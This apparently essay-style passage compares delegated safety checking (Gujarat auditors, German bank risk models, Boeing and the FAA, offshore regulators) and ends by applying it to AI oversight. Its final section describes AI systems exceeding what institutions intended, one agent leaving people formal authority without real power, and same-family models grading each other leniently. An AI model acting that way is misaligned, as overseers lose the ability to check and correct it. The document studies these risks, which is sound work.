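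The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that the extreme readings are real, because those plants had long records of violations.

The results also can't be used to separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. There are some clues. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at a plant under the old rules became more accurate at such plants. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing numbers. A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which Duflo and colleagues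 cite, found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

Auditors in Gujarat who reported readings they had never taken must have known that their reports were false. The practice could spread through competition, without anyone infiltrating the regulator, because honest auditors charged more and reported worse results. Gujarat is therefore good evidence that dependence can ruin a system of checks without central direction, though it is weak evidence that this can happen without anybody noticing.

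### Banks that rate their own borrowers

Bank capital is shareholders' money that can absorb losses on loans. Under the Basel II accord, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could hold less capital against a loan if its own models estimated a low probability that the borrower would default within a year. So the bank was assessing risk for the regulator, and it saved money if its estimate was low.

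Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared these estimates with borrowers' later defaults. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 large ones chose to use their own models. Supervisors had to approve each set of models first, so banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, which took up to five years. Meanwhile, the banks also estimated default risk for loans still under the old system, where the estimates did not affect capital requirements.

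| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate affected the bank's capital | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Estimate did not affect it | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The recession after the financial crisis does not explain the difference. The banks underestimated defaults on the first group of loans every year, including during the recovery, while their estimates for the second group were close in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

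The averages could still mislead if the two groups contained different kinds of borrower. The main test therefore compares estimates that different banks made for the same firm in the same year. The banks were all estimating the same thing, because a firm that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them. Their estimates were 22% to 29% lower where the estimate affected capital. Supervisors had tended to approve the better models first, so the lower estimates should, if anything, have been more accurate.

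The researchers calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more for the unsecured part of these loans, if actual default rates had been used instead of predicted ones. The error was proportionally greatest among the loans that the banks rated safest, of which they predicted 0.06% would default and 0.53% did. Banks with less capital to spare also gave lower estimates of default risk for the same firm than better-capitalised banks.

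It is less clear whether anybody at the banks meant to mislead the supervisors. The banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on the loans whose risk they understated and 7.9% on the others. Behn and colleagues infer that the banks knew about the risk, since lenders do not normally charge more for safer loans. However, the researchers had to estimate the interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

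They also consider a more innocent explanation. When several banks compete to lend to a firm, the bank with the most optimistic view of it is likely to win the business. That bank will then accumulate borrowers whom its model overrates, even if no employee has touched the model. This fits their finding that banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when they moved a portfolio to the new system, and that the bias was worse in loans made after the reform than in loans from the year before it. The researchers accept that this may have happened too, but the interest rates make them doubt that it explains all of the bias. They do not accuse the banks of fraud.

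They also don't claim that the banks had captured the supervisors. The supervisors had to assess hundreds of models, one at a time, without seeing the interest rates the banks charged, and each model had so few loans behind it that it was hard to prove any single one wrong. But the German central bank had collected the loan data for supervision, and the bias is plain when the records are combined. Overlooking available evidence is one sign of drift.

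In the United States, several banks often share one large corporate loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 very large banks for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrowers. The estimated probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

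The pattern remains when Plosser and Santos compare each bank with itself at times when it had more or less capital, so the explanation is not simply that optimists run the banks with little capital. They found it mostly in loans to private companies, where a bank has more discretion. But their benchmark is the median estimate among the banks that share a loan, not the actual default rate. The comparison would therefore miss an error that all the banks made, such as being too optimistic about a borrower.

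The two studies disagree about which borrowers' risk estimates are most biased. Required capital rises steeply with estimated risk for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Behn and colleagues reason that banks gain most by lowering their estimates for safe borrowers, and they found the most bias there. Plosser and Santos found the most bias for risky borrowers, reasoning that banks must lower those estimates further to save the same amount. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), repeats this result. If opposite results can both count as signs of a motive, neither adds much to the basic comparison of the same borrower at different banks.

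Banks also disagree about default risk for ordinary reasons. A Federal Reserve study of nine banks that shared loans found large differences in their default estimates, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace some of the disagreement to differences between credit models and some to incentives and private information. So a regulator can't assume that the bank with the lower of two estimates is dishonest.

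### Bias that the checker does not notice

Accountants who audit a company work for the company they are judging. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) propose that professionals in this position often don't know how far it has compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction". If they are right, honest people will produce biased checks, and asking those people whether they feel biased will not reveal it.

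*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

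The eight-point difference is modest, and a second measure, how favourably the auditors valued the disputed items, did not differ significantly. But the auditors had very little reason to lean either way, since there was no real client, no money was at stake and nobody had to defend an answer. They also had strong reason to watch for bias, because they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

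The experiment cannot show whether the auditors believed their own answers. To test that, the researchers recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four. In each group, one person was buying a company, one was selling it, and each had an agent. All four read the same information. The agents first advised their clients on the price, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if this valuation was close to one made by a panel of professors, which was $14 million.

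The sellers' agents privately valued the company at an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although agents who had only been pretending for their clients should have stopped at this point. When asked how much their role had shifted their valuations, the agents gave answers that accounted for only about $1 million of the almost $8 million gap. They knew they were biased, but not by how much, so they could not correct for it.

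How agents were paid did not significantly affect their private valuations. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing by favouring the client, gave valuations that leaned towards the client's side. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, whether agents had chatted with their clients or never met them also made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against Kwak's emphasis on relationships, because a few minutes of conversation is a poor substitute for years of working together and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. In the same experiment, 57% of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% were right.

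These volunteers, mostly in their twenties, were paid a few dollars to value a company they had just read about. They saw their client's estimate before giving their own, and may reasonably have treated it as information. But the effect of the role remained after the researchers allowed for the client's estimate, which suggests that imitation doesn't fully explain it.

So bias does not need intent, at least where the evidence leaves room for judgment. Moore and colleagues conclude that heavier penalties for fraud will do little to prevent errors that people don't know they are making. Changing the auditors' incentives did remove most of the false reports in Gujarat, but an auditor who invents a reading knows the truth or how to find it, and needs only a reason to report it. An engineer who must decide whether pilots will respond to a fault in time has no instrument to read, and is in much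 the same position as the agents who had to guess a company's value. Surveys of such engineers, like the one Boeing gave its designees, can measure only the pressure that people notice.

### When self-checking gave good results

Some of the best evidence in favour of self-assessment comes from the same German banks. Their estimates were fairly accurate and, if anything, too cautious when they had no effect on capital. The banks had the skill to judge their borrowers and probably knew more about them than any supervisor did. They also had a reason to be careful, because they still needed supervisors to approve the models behind these estimates. A company's good record in a trial period may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave once it has the authority it wants.

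Firms that write their own plans can also do better than firms that only follow rules. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) examined American states that required manufacturers to plan how they would reduce their use and release of toxic chemicals. Plants in those states cut their releases by more than plants elsewhere. Plants report their own releases, so some of the improvement could be in the reporting, and the evidence from Gujarat is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every plan a company writes for its regulator is worthless.

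*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, 2010) studied American plants that had committed to policing their own compliance with environmental law. Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a history of violations were less likely to keep it. Self-policing therefore worked best as an addition to inspection, and among companies with better compliance records, which needed it least. Agencies that delegate because they are short of inspectors are giving up the close monitoring that makes self-policing work.

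Reputation can also give auditors a reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge higher prices even in Gujarat, presumably because a few plants wanted a report that people would believe. There were clearly too few such plants to keep auditors honest across the whole market.

### Who selects, who pays and who back-checks

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who back-checks | Result |
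|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody | Compliance overstated by 29 points |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, on a fifth of readings | Compliance overstated by about 5 points |
| German loans, estimate affects capital | The bank | The bank, which gains from a low estimate | Supervisors, who review the model | Defaults underestimated by about a third |
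| German loans, estimate does not affect capital | The bank | The bank, which gains nothing from a low estimate | Supervisors, who have yet to approve the model | Defaults overestimated by about a fifth |

In Gujarat, all three answers changed together and the reports improved greatly. The German comparison is more surprising, because the bank selected and paid the people who made the estimates in both cases. The cases differed in whether the bank gained from a particular estimate. A regulator should therefore ask what the checker's employer stands to gain, as well as who pays the checker. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar study of companies with credit ratings from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

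But changing who pays is unlikely to be enough. The agents on a fixed fee in the laboratory still favoured their clients, so a designee whose salary came from a central pool might still see a design as the company's engineers do. Random assignment deals with more of the problem, because a company can't choose a checker for being agreeable, and a checker gains nothing from a reputation for leniency. But it is harder to arrange where the work requires years of familiarity with one company's products. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases, which would give checkers time to learn the work but also to adopt the company's outlook.

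Back-checks differ in what they examine. The German supervisors reviewed the banks' models, much as the FAA reviewed Boeing's procedures. The engineering colleges in Gujarat took a second reading at the same chimney. They did not need the auditor's notes, and the auditor could not know which readings they would repeat. This would be harder for aircraft regulators, because a second reviewer usually starts from documents that the manufacturer wrote, and Boeing's documents did not fully explain MCAS. To back-check effectively, reviewers would have needed their own time in the simulator.

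## Before and after: what happened when regulators took powers back

After the MAX crashes and the Macondo blowout, the US government tightened its oversight of both industries. In July 2026 it reversed a central part of each reform.

These changes allow only a weak before-and-after comparison. No closely matched company kept its powers when Boeing lost them, so there is no control case. The pandemic, the long grounding of the MAX and a new law all came within two years of the crashes, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one change. Reforms also tend to follow disasters, and disasters are rare, so the next few years would usually look better even if the reform did nothing. The comparison is more useful for checking whether a promised change took place and whether the kind of failure it was meant to prevent happened anyway.

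### Two kinds of approval

The FAA approves an airliner at more than one stage. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a guide for Congress, distinguishes approval of the design from the airworthiness certificate that every finished aircraft needs. The certificate confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

MCAS was part of the MAX's approved design, so an inspector who issued a certificate for a new MAX in 2018 could have done the job perfectly and still let it through. Inspectors are meant to catch faults like the broken warning light before they issue the certificate.

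The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of problems with production quality. Taking back that power suited the 787's problems, but Boeing's authority to issue the certificates had little to do with the MAX crashes.

### What the 2020 law changed

The reforms to design approval came mainly from the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. Several provisions deal directly with failures in the MAX case:

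- Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve or reject each new designee. A company with approved safeguards can let a nominee start work for up to 30 days while the FAA decides.
- The FAA must assign its own advisers to the designees at large manufacturers, and neither the company nor the agency may stop them from talking to each other.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any failure they rate as hazardous or catastrophic, and about software that an aircraft needs in order to handle acceptably. They face fines of up to $1 million per violation.
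- The FAA may not delegate a system safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.

The last of these rules would have required the FAA to examine the four-second assumption about pilots before it delegated the analyses that covered MCAS. The law also repealed 2018 provisions that had pushed the agency to make full use of delegation, and it banned bonuses to FAA staff for meeting certification deadlines.

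The FAA's approval of a smaller model, the 737 MAX-7, in August 2026 gives some idea of how the agency now works. The FAA (2026) said that over almost a decade it had "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. Earlier oversight in those areas had failed to catch the problems with MCAS. The agency also required changes to the flight-control software and a redesigned engine anti-ice system.

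This suggests the FAA took back some of the important design work. But the agency wrote that description itself, and "directly reviewed" could mean anything from repeating a simulator test to reading a document that Boeing wrote.

Taking a test back from Boeing does not by itself make the FAA independent of the company. Before the grounded MAX could return to service, the agency ran simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted. According to Elias, the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing improperly influenced at least one of these tests and that at least one FAA pilot appeared to have been complicit.

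### What the expert panel found

The 2020 law also required a panel of outside experts and FAA staff to examine how companies like Boeing used their delegated powers. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven staff surveys, and held over 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

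In 2021 Boeing moved the management of its designees away from the design engineers, and in 2022 it gave the designees an ombudsperson to consult. The panel thought the new structure left less room for interference and retaliation. But managers could still punish designees through their pay or furlough ranking. Some designees said their assignments had changed without their asking. Others still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones. The company supervisor who influenced an engineer's pay and promotion also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

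The legal ban on interference may not cover much of this. According to Elias, the law describes interference as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior," such as threats, and also includes giving designees other duties that get in the way of their delegated work. A disappointing pay rise is not blatant, and a designee would struggle to prove the reason for it.

The panel could not say whether retaliation had become rarer. It asked Boeing for measurements of how well the new safeguards worked, but Boeing provided none. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. Repeating the 2016 Boeing survey's question about reporting pressure, and publishing the response rate, would give a better comparison than more interviews.

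The panel heard that in some cases FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the agency's own oversight team and the designees, without consulting either. Engineers had made a similar complaint about the rudder cable and the lightning foil. The panel also heard that FAA staff sometimes asked designees about matters outside their delegated work, such as quality control and suppliers, and advised the FAA to stop this.

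That advice protects designees from being caught between two employers. But it is hard to reconcile with the history of MCAS, in which designees had no duty to tell the FAA what they knew. The new law requires the company to disclose such information, so the FAA still depends on Boeing to recognise what is important and report it.

The panel warned of "natural drift" in organisations and wanted people inside and outside Boeing to keep reviewing the changes, many of which were incomplete.

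### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, as the panel was finishing its work, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a section of cabin wall that fills the opening for an exit some airlines do not need. Eight people had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the four bolts that stop the plug from sliding upward were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft on October 31, 2023.

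The aircraft had received its airworthiness certificate on October 25, according to Ebrahimji's CNN report, *This Alaska Airlines Boeing lost its door plug in flight*. Judging by the dates, FAA staff almost certainly issued it. Boeing had lost the power to issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, and the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) still describes the agency as issuing the certificate for every new one.

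The final check had little chance of finding the missing bolts. Boeing workers had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets beside it. Boeing's procedures called for a removal record, which would have led to an inspection once the plug was closed again. Nobody created the record, so nobody inspected the plug. Insulation and wall panels then covered the area. An inspector would have had to take the cabin wall apart to see that the bolts were missing, and the paperwork gave no reason to do that.

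The accident therefore shows that moving the last inspection from Boeing to the FAA was not enough to keep a dangerous aircraft out of service. A Boeing designee would probably have missed these bolts too. The move may still have helped if FAA staff caught other defects that Boeing's staff would have passed.

The FAA had better opportunities earlier in production. Boeing's instruction for removing parts had caused trouble for at least ten years. By 2023 it was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases in which it applied. Boeing had substantially revised it 11 times in a decade. Between 2018 and 2023 the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases. Boeing disclosed nine of them, and the FAA found the other seven. The FAA accepted Boeing's corrective actions, but the problems continued.

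In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors audited the 737 factory 76 times and alleged 68 violations, but none of the allegations specifically cited the instruction on removing parts. The agency had five inspectors assigned to the 737 line. It used a scoring system to decide how closely to watch each factory, but Boeing's output, range of models and use of suppliers alone put its main factories in the highest risk category every time. The inspectors the NTSB interviewed did not know how the system chose areas for them to examine.

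The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers. Its summary, *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, also lists the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance and audit planning activities" as a contributing cause. The FAA's failure looks like drift, because each correction probably seemed reasonable when the agency accepted it, and its systems were poor at showing that the same problem kept returning. Auditing Boeing's production was the FAA's own job, so the case shows that a regulator can lose control even of checks it has never delegated.

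The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, conceded that the agency's oversight "was too hands-off," Fortune (2024) reported. Transportation Department auditors called its oversight of 737 and 787 production "not effective," according to Flying's *‘Not a One-Year Project’*. The FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build and sent more inspectors to its factory.

A week after the accident, Whitaker had also said it was time to "re-examine the delegation of authority." Fortune (2024) reported that the FAA would consider giving Boeing's inspection powers to an independent third party. If the FAA had chosen and paid that party, the arrangement would have resembled the new audit rules in Gujarat. Instead, the agency renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025.

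### Alternating weeks

From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, as the FAA (2025) had announced. The next month, the agency raised Boeing's production limit from 38 MAXs a month to 42, according to Yamat and Funk (2025). On July 20, 2026, Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all aircraft of both types. The FAA (2026) explained that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in Boeing's weeks and its own.

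This comparison is better than most before-and-after evidence because both sides checked aircraft from the same factories over the same months, so a general change in Boeing's production would have affected both. If Boeing's staff had been much more lenient than the FAA's, their weeks should have produced fewer findings. However, Boeing's staff presumably knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and they may have been stricter than usual because the company wanted its power back. The German banks also made careful estimates while they were waiting for approval.

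A bigger problem with relying on agreement is that two checkers who miss the same defect still agree. In an invented example, each side checks 100 aircraft. In each group, 20 have a visible defect and two have one hidden behind a wall panel.

| | FAA's weeks | Boeing's weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft checked | 100 | 100 |
| Visible defects present | 20 | 20 |
| Visible defects found | 18 | 18 |
| Hidden defects present | 2 | 2 |
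| Hidden defects found | 0 | 0 |
| Total findings | 18 | 18 |

Both groups have the same results, and four aircraft with hidden defects go into service. If each group had ten hidden defects instead of two, both totals would still be 18. The comparison can therefore reveal a difference between the checkers but not a weakness they share.

Having both sides check the same aircraft would help only a little. If each independently found 18 of the 20 visible defects, about 16 would appear on both lists. A standard way to estimate the total is to multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, which gives 18 × 18 ÷ 16, or about 20. That is correct for the visible defects but misses the hidden ones, which are on neither list. Finding those requires a different kind of check, such as removing wall panels. If 2% of aircraft had a hidden defect, opening up 100 chosen at random would have about an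 87% chance of revealing at least one.

Serious defects may also be too rare for anyone to learn much about them from eight months of data. After the door plug failed, airlines inspected nearly all of the 171 aircraft the FAA had grounded and found no others with missing bolts. At 42 a month, Boeing would build 336 MAXs in eight months, or 168 for each side to check. A defect that affects one aircraft in 170 would turn up about once on each side, even if both sides were sure to notice it. The FAA's announcement gives no counts, so outsiders can't tell how many findings the comparison is based on.

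The FAA's other argument for returning the power is stronger. Inspectors who don't have to issue airworthiness certificates at the end of production can spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. The door plug failure supports this. A Boeing photograph shows the plug closed without its bolts, which anyone who knew what to look for could have noticed before the wall panels went on.

Whether aircraft become safer will depend on how inspectors use the time they save on final checks. The expert panel heard that experienced FAA staff were leaving too, and if the agency does not replace them, it could give up the final check without gaining much oversight earlier in production. If the FAA published how many hours inspectors spend on the factory floor and what they find, others could judge whether the exchange was worthwhile. The FAA can also take back the power to issue certificates,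 as it did in 2019 and 2022.

### Offshore: separated, then merged

The main American reform after the oil spill changed whom the safety inspectors worked for. In May 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered MMS broken up. The staff who collected revenue moved to a separate office that October. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing and BSEE took over safety. The head of the safety agency was no longer responsible for selling leases, although both bureaus still answered to the interior secretary.

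The government also made safety management systems compulsory, which gave companies more of the checking to do. Each company had to identify its own hazards, write procedures to control them and audit the results. From 2013 the rules called for accredited outside auditors, but the companies chose and paid them, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old rules. BSEE kept the power to order audits or carry them out itself. The change still filled a gap, because the rules that applied at Macondo had not required these systems.

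Separating safety oversight from lease sales did not settle how strict the safety agency would be. In 2016 BSEE issued a rule under which organisations it had approved would verify companies' blowout preventers. In 2019, under a new administration, it loosened its control over who did the checking by dropping the approval requirement and letting companies use independent third parties that met its criteria.

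Britain also separated responsibility for oil production and offshore safety after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. The Department of Energy had been responsible for both. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the department's inspections had been too superficial to test how the operator managed safety. In 1991 the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces in general and has no stake in oil production, took over offshore safety. Under 1992 rules, a company must write a safety case, which sets out the major hazards on an installation and how it will control them. The company thus does much of the analysis, but the regulator must accept the safety case before the installation can operate. American companies need no such approval for their safety management systems. The lower European death rates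 that the spill commission cited could owe something to the approval requirement, the regulator's independence or neither. Britain introduced the two so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

The United States kept its offshore leasing and safety bureaus separate for less than 15 years. On July 10, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging them into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The order "reunifies" the bureaus, according to wording quoted in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026).

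There is a reasonable case for putting leasing and safety in a single agency. Their staff study the same seabed and deal with the same companies, so they could share expertise and avoid asking for the same information twice. A separate safety bureau is also open to political pressure, which may explain why BSEE changed its policy in 2019.

Critics think the merger brings back the conflict that weakened MMS. Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked the GAO to investigate whether the department was "collapsing the firewall" between developing resources and overseeing safety (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). Stevenson also reported that people who had investigated offshore regulation after the spill warned that the merger could harm oversight.

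Carrigan's work on MMS partly supports the critics, since he blamed the agency's conflicting mandates more than industry control. The new agency has two of MMS's three jobs, and its leaders will again have to choose between them when a safety dispute delays drilling. But the separation between the bureaus was never complete, because they shared a boss who could make the same choice.

Large blowouts are too rare to settle the argument soon. Better early evidence would be how often the new agency refuses a permit or orders a platform to stop work, compared with BSEE's record for similar operations.

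## The argument that the pattern carries over to AI

An institution that relies on AI judgment, meaning an AI system's assessment or recommendation, may be in much the same position as the FAA was when it delegated checks to Boeing. The argument that it will lose control in the same way goes roughly like this:

1. The institution has more to check than its staff can handle.
2. AI judgment is cheaper than theirs and often better, so the institution starts to use it.
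3. Staff can't read everything the AI produces, so they review a sample.
4. They get less practice and lose skill, and a review team that seldom finds anything struggles to defend its budget.
5. Few errors come to light, which the institution takes as a reason to rely on the AI more.
6. The remaining errors survive in the places where nobody looks any more.

Nothing in this requires an AI with bad intentions or an official who wants to give up control.

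### How well the steps hold up

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) supports the middle of the argument. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, produce plans and results faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Users who have to approve one action after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. The paper also returns to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least ready to step in when most needed.

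Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, reached a similar view after interviewing 14 experts in security, intelligence and AI. As agents prove useful, operators read their output less critically and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. The researchers call one version of this "institutional compromise", in which an institution legitimately deploys an AI that then goes beyond what the institution intended. They think today's AI systems already have the abilities this requires, but acknowledge that there is no confirmed real case of AI loss of control to test their framework against.

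*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) goes further, arguing that institutions that see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it, until people can no longer contest the AI's decisions and the loss becomes irreversible. The aviation record is evidence against irreversibility, since the FAA twice took powers back from Boeing. But it could do so only because it still employed people who knew how to inspect an aircraft. Mitchell and her co-authors are less fatalistic, and recommend rotating reviewers and giving them regular practice without the AI.

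Overseers don't necessarily lose control by reviewing only a sample of decisions. A reform in Gujarat that made auditors much more accurate included back-checks on a fifth of readings. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide 100,000 benefit claims a year, and its staff re-examine 300 at random and find no mistakes. If the staff would recognise any mistake they saw, the agency can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If they have lost so much skill that they would recognise only half, the agency can be equally confident only that the rate is below about 2%, or 2,000 wrong decisions a year. The agency can't tell from the sample what share of mistakes its staff miss.

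The argument also doesn't imply that the institution will make more mistakes. In the earlier made-up example, close oversight let 6% of hazards escape. An AI checker that caught 97% would let only 3% escape even if the regulator reviewed nothing, so closing the review office would make flying safer. But if the AI later caught only 85%, perhaps because its developer updated it or manufacturers adopted a design unlike anything in its training data, 15% would escape. With the same 20 programmes a year and a serious hazard in one of every 100, that is an escape every 33 years instead of every 167. Nobody would notice the change from accidents for a long time, and the regulator would no longer have the reviewers who could have noticed it by other means.

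An institution can correct itself when its mistakes show up quickly. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues describe an example in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, and it cut back on hiring. Service quality then fell, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring again. A safety regulator gets such clear feedback much less often.

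### Three ways to rely on AI

How closely this resembles delegated oversight depends on whose AI it is and what it checks.

An independent overseer can use AI as a tool. A regulator, for example, might have a model search a manufacturer's safety documents for contradictions. The regulator chooses the model, pays for it and can replace it, and the manufacturer has no say. Staff may still show automation bias, accepting a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. That is a real danger, but it is closer to trusting a faulty instrument than to letting Boeing appoint the inspectors, because the regulator has not handed any of the checking to the manufacturer.

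A regulator can also rely on AI that the regulated party supplies or runs. German bank supervisors did something like this when they let banks calculate risk with their own statistical models. An AI developer that uses one of its models to grade the safety tests of the next would be in a similar position. Such an arrangement is delegated oversight in the full sense, because the party with the most to gain from a lenient answer chooses the checker, sets it up and sees the results first.

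Finally, an AI model can check another of the same family, meaning one from the same developer or one trained on much the same data. When Boeing's staff wanted approval for their description of MCAS, they asked a designee who was also a colleague. AI models have no employer to please, but one that reviews a closely related model's work may likewise find the same things reasonable. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that people can't oversee AI agents that sift battlefield data in real time, so any oversight would have to go through another AI, which would also have to interpret what it saw. The paper leaves open whether that is good enough.

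An overseer that starts by using AI as a tool can end up in either of the other positions without deciding to. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software. With so few suppliers, a manufacturer could write its safety assessment with the same model that the regulator uses to review it. An agency that regulates AI companies may also have to buy its tools from one of them.

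### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors made a similar argument about whole societies, calling the process gradual disempowerment. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and decisions, and they depend on them less as AI takes over. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises their expectation that people will lose their jobs and their say in economic decisions, AI-generated content will change the culture, and states will come to run effectively without citizens taking part. No AI has to seize power for this to happen, but people cannot in practice reverse the result.

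The rudder cable dispute at the FAA is a small example of the influence they expect people to lose. Managers had to overrule their specialists openly, which left records for Congress to find. If an AI model had done the specialists' work, the managers might not have needed anyone's agreement.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that in the mechanism Kulveit and co-authors describe, many systems compete and none needs to intend the outcome. It argues that a single AI agent, correctly instructed to promote people's welfare, could produce the same outcome, because its best strategy might be to leave people with formal authority but no real power. If so, an observer who saw only the result couldn't tell whether it came from drift or from one system's strategy. Investigators have the same difficulty distinguishing drift from capture.

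Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. An institution in control can choose and revise its goals, has a working cycle of sensing, deciding and acting, and has enough capacity to handle disturbances. Its parts also pursue goals that fit with those of the whole. AI can damage any of these, and people can lose control without an AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. An organisation that adopts the goals an AI recommends may drift from its own values "without any single decision being clearly wrong."

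One of their examples is a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026. Many people thought its slogan, which an AI tool had reportedly generated, mocked the country's pro-democracy movement. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. People also sign human-written documents without reading them, so this is weak evidence about AI in particular. It is better evidence that the number of approvers is a poor measure of how much checking they do.

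The definition is so broad that a skidding truck and a broken thermostat both count as losses of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have long existed. Showing that AI creates a special problem would require evidence that these losses become more common or harder to reverse when institutions use it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests one reason they might. Teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

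Jedlička mainly criticises the scenario for leaving out resistance. Every feedback loop in it makes things worse, and society slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition." He expects people to organise, argue and fight over AI, which could slow, reverse or redirect the process. The reforms that followed the MAX crashes partly support him, but most of the resistance to delegation came only after the crashes, and the FAA has since returned some of the powers it took back. Opposition seems to work best after a visible failure, but the argument about AI mostly concerns errors that nobody sees.

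Another objection is that powerful people rarely give up power by accident. A minister or a company's shareholders could ask a trustworthy AI whether a planned change would leave them without control, and refuse if it would. On this view, the more likely danger is that a few people use AI to gain power over everyone else. This is a strong objection to the most extreme version of gradual disempowerment, in which all humans lose out. It is a weaker objection to the concern that regulators will lose their ability to check companies' work, because this can happen without any powerful person losing anything, and some may prefer a regulator that asks fewer questions.

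### How AI differs from a human designee

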